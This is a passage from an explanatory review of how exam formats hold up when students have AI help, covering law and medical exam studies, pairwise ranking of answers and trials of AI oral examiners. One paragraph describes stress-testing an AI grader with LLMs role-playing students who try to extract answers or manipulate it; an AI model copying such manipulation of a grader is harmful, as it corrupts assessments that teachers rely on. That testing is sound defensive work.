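A new problem tests whether students can use an idea outside the setting where they learned it. For the disease question, a teacher could ask how likely the person is to be ill after a second, independent test also comes back positive. Of the 90 ill people who tested positive once, 81 will test positive again, and so will about 80 of the 891 healthy people. The chance of illness is therefore 81 in 161, or about 50%. A student who memorised the first solution still has to realise that the calculation now starts with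 only the people who tested positive once.

Whether a problem is unseen depends on the student as well as the question. A student who has practised with repeated tests may solve it from memory, while another may fail only because they don't know what "independent" means. If students get different versions, the teacher also has to check that the versions are equally hard.

### When students have AI help

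Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave law students exams with and without access to GPT-4, then the strongest model available. According to Nagl, students with GPT-4's help scored 29 percentile points higher on multiple-choice questions. They did no better on essays. The multiple-choice questions were simpler than the essays, so the format may not be the only cause of the difference.

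The weakest students gained the most from GPT-4, while the strongest did worse with it than without it. This narrowed the gap between them, so an exam where students use GPT-4 is less useful for finding out who knows the material.

Essays did not resist AI because the model was bad at writing them. With the best prompts, GPT-4 working alone outperformed both the average student and the average student who had access to it. Newer models do better still. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that professors at the University of Maryland had OpenAI's o3 take their final exams and graded it on the same curve as their students. It earned grades from A+ to B, whereas GPT-4-turbo had earned B+ to D three semesters earlier. When the professors repeated the experiment in 2026, GPT-5.5 did not noticeably improve on o3, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting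 better at law school exams?*

Unsupervised multiple choice questions hold up no better. In *When AI models take the exam*, five models averaged between 7.46 and 9.88 per course on the final exams of four medical courses in Spain, while the students averaged between 4.28 and 7.32.

AI can still help students learn. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students, in which those who used AI to combine legal sources did 50 to 70% better on that task. They also did better on a later analysis without AI. When everyone used AI to revise a memo at the end, weak drafts often improved but strong ones sometimes got worse, so the quality of the final memo was a poor guide to who had written the best analysis alone.

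### Ranking answers in pairs

A teacher who can't decide whether an essay deserves 62 or 65 may still find it easy to say which of two essays is better. In pairwise comparison, graders only pick the better of two answers, and a program turns many of these choices into a ranking. The program gives each answer a strength and calculates the chance that one answer beats another from the difference between their strengths, using the formula that earlier related a student's ability to a question's difficulty. It sets the strengths to fit the graders' choices as closely as possible.

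*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, with prompts asking for excellent, good or intermediate work. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric from legal experts or compared three answers in pairs.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
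| --- | --- | --- |
| Single comparisons that favoured the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | .91 | .15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Pooling the lawyers' judgments makes the gap look much larger. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels for a task. A majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time if each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each is right 54.2% of the time. The rank correlations therefore describe what a large panel can do, and a teacher grading alone should expect results closer to the first row.

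The time saving may also disappear in practice, because a reliable ranking needs several comparisons for each answer. If every answer appears in ten comparisons, and each comparison covers two answers, the total is five comparisons per answer, or almost ten minutes.

The artificial quality levels are another reason for caution, because the prompts varied qualities such as depth and nuance, while the rubrics may have measured other things. About three-quarters of the comparisons on a single rubric criterion were ties. Real students' answers often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric should capture those differences better.

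Better answers were also longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer in a pair was longer, they estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better answer. Applying that estimate to the overall result would leave a success rate of about 56%, only slightly above the rubric's 54%, although length may have helped the rubric scores too. Good legal work may also require more words, so preferring the longer answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

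All eight LLMs that Yang and colleagues tested also recovered the intended order better by comparing pairs than by using the rubric. But Nagl reports that on the US law exams Cope and colleagues studied, using the professor's rubric to compare pairs produced no closer agreement with the professor than ordinary rubric grading.

Pairwise comparison also gives students no reasons for their grades and has no pass mark. Even if every script in a class deserves to fail, one will still come first. A teacher could add a few scripts with agreed grades to the pool and see which new scripts rank above the one graded as a borderline pass. Nagl notes that nobody has yet tested comparisons that combine such reference scripts with a reason for each criterion.

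### Oral exams with an AI examiner

In an oral exam, students have to answer follow-up questions within seconds, which makes it harder to pass off an LLM's work as their own. The exam can also show whether they can explain and defend what they submitted. Oral exams have been used less widely because they take up examiners' time. In trials in 2025 and 2026, AI did some or all of the examining.

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes the final exam of a course on AI products at New York University (NYU). A synthetic voice questioned 73 students about their own projects and a case from the course, and three LLMs then graded the transcripts. At Illinois, Challen and Zilles used the typed conversations described earlier. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe medical students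 in Beijing who interviewed a simulated patient aloud.

| | NYU | Illinois | Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 73, in two cohorts | 11 | 92 |
| Typical length | 22 and 30 minutes | 19 to 30 minutes | Up to 15 minutes |
| Cost per exam | $0.29 and $0.96 for grading, plus speech | $0.27 | Not reported |
| Agreement | All three models gave the same score on 29% and 49% of ratings | A later AI re-grade matched the original grade in 35% of cases | Intraclass correlation (ICC) of .51 with faculty |

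At NYU, a $99 monthly subscription paid for the speech service. Without the subscription, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40 in total, compared with about $21 per student for two human graders at $25 an hour. Writing a new exam and rubric took four to eight hours.

The NYU models first graded independently, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own. The share of identical scores rose from 29% to 74% in the first cohort and from 49% to 86% in the second. This is weak evidence that the grades improved, because graders who see each other's scores tend to agree more. The course instructor and a teaching assistant graded the first 36 exams too, though this was not a blinded test. The instructor's grades were closest to those of the most lenient model, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence for them.

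The examiner also made mistakes that could affect the result. In the first cohort, it asked several questions at once in 31% of its question turns, so students had to remember the questions as well as answer them. A program that detected these turns and asked the model to try again reduced the share to 11%. When the prompt told the model to choose one of eight cases at random, it chose the same case in six of the first seven exams, which would have made it easy for students to tell each other which case to expect. Ipeirotis and Rizakos fixed this by having ordinary code choose the case.

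About two-thirds of the NYU students who answered a survey agreed that the exam tested their understanding. The share who found it more stressful than a written exam fell from 83% to 63% after the improvements. One international student knew the material but struggled to express it in English under pressure. An oral exam can therefore fail a student who understands the topic but needs more time to speak.

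The NYU students took the exam at home and recorded themselves on video. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that a fluent student could repeat answers that a second AI gave through an earpiece without anyone noticing. At Illinois, Challen and Zilles also ran an end-of-term exam on supervised, locked-down computers, where this kind of cheating is much harder.

Before the course, Challen and Zilles tested their system on LLMs playing students who tried to extract answers or manipulate the grader. An LLM playing an ignorant student tends to reveal what it knows, so they based the test questions on a made-up scientific method. After revisions, all six cheating characters got the lowest grade. The tests included no character who knew the material but needed prompting, so the tests didn't reveal the over-crediting described earlier.

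In Beijing, the AI scores differed from the faculty scores by an average of 3.1 points out of 100. Giving every student the average faculty score would have produced a smaller error, about 2.7 points, because nearly all the students did well. The AI and faculty scores agreed more closely on whether students had asked for the right information (an ICC of .54) than on how well they communicated (.29). Only one faculty member scored each student, and some were clearly harsher than others, so part of the disagreement came from the human scores. Gao and colleagues consider the system suitable for practice, but not for high-stakes decisions on its own.

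AI graders may be more consistent than human examiners. In *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders* (Huang, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), six LLMs and three surgeons graded answers to simulated surgical oral exams. The LLMs' grades were fairly consistent, while the surgeons disagreed so much that their score on the same measure of consistency was negative. But the exams covered only three cases and LLMs gave all the answers, so the study is weak evidence about grading real surgeons.

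### The formats compared

In the table, (E) marks entries that rest mainly on experiments or audits, and (A) marks those that rest on argument. Together, the last two columns show whether a format still works outside a supervised exam. The column on AI help assumes nobody is watching the student.

| Format | Can it be graded correctly? | Does success require understanding? | Does it work when students grade themselves? | Does it work with AI help available? |
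| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical answer | Yes, if equivalent forms count (A) | Partly; wrong reasoning can give the right number (A) | Yes (A) | No (A) |
| Multiple choice | Yes, if the key is right (A) | Partly; students can guess (A) | Yes (A) | No (E) |
| Short answer with explicit points | Mostly, with a solution (E) | Partly; memorised phrases can pass (A) | Poorly; many false passes (E) | No (A) |
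| Code with tests | Mostly, but tests can be faulty (E) | Partly; the student may not be able to explain it (A) | Yes, by running the tests (A) | No (A) |
| Computer-checked proof | Yes, if the formal statement matches the question (A) | Mostly, if the student wrote the proof (A) | Yes (A) | No (A) |
| Finding an error | The location, yes; the explanation, less reliably (A) | Partly; recognising a mistake is not solving the problem (A) | Partly (A) | No (A) |
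| Unseen problem | Depends on the type of answer (A) | Mostly, if it is new to the student (A) | Depends on the type of answer (A) | No (A) |
| Essay | Varies greatly with the task and rubric (E) | Partly; fluent writing can hide gaps (A) | Poorly, at least without a rubric (E) | No (E) |
| Oral exam | Moderately well in early trials (E) | Mostly, if the examiner doesn't supply the answers (A) | No; it needs an examiner (A) | Partly; live coaching is hard to detect (A) |
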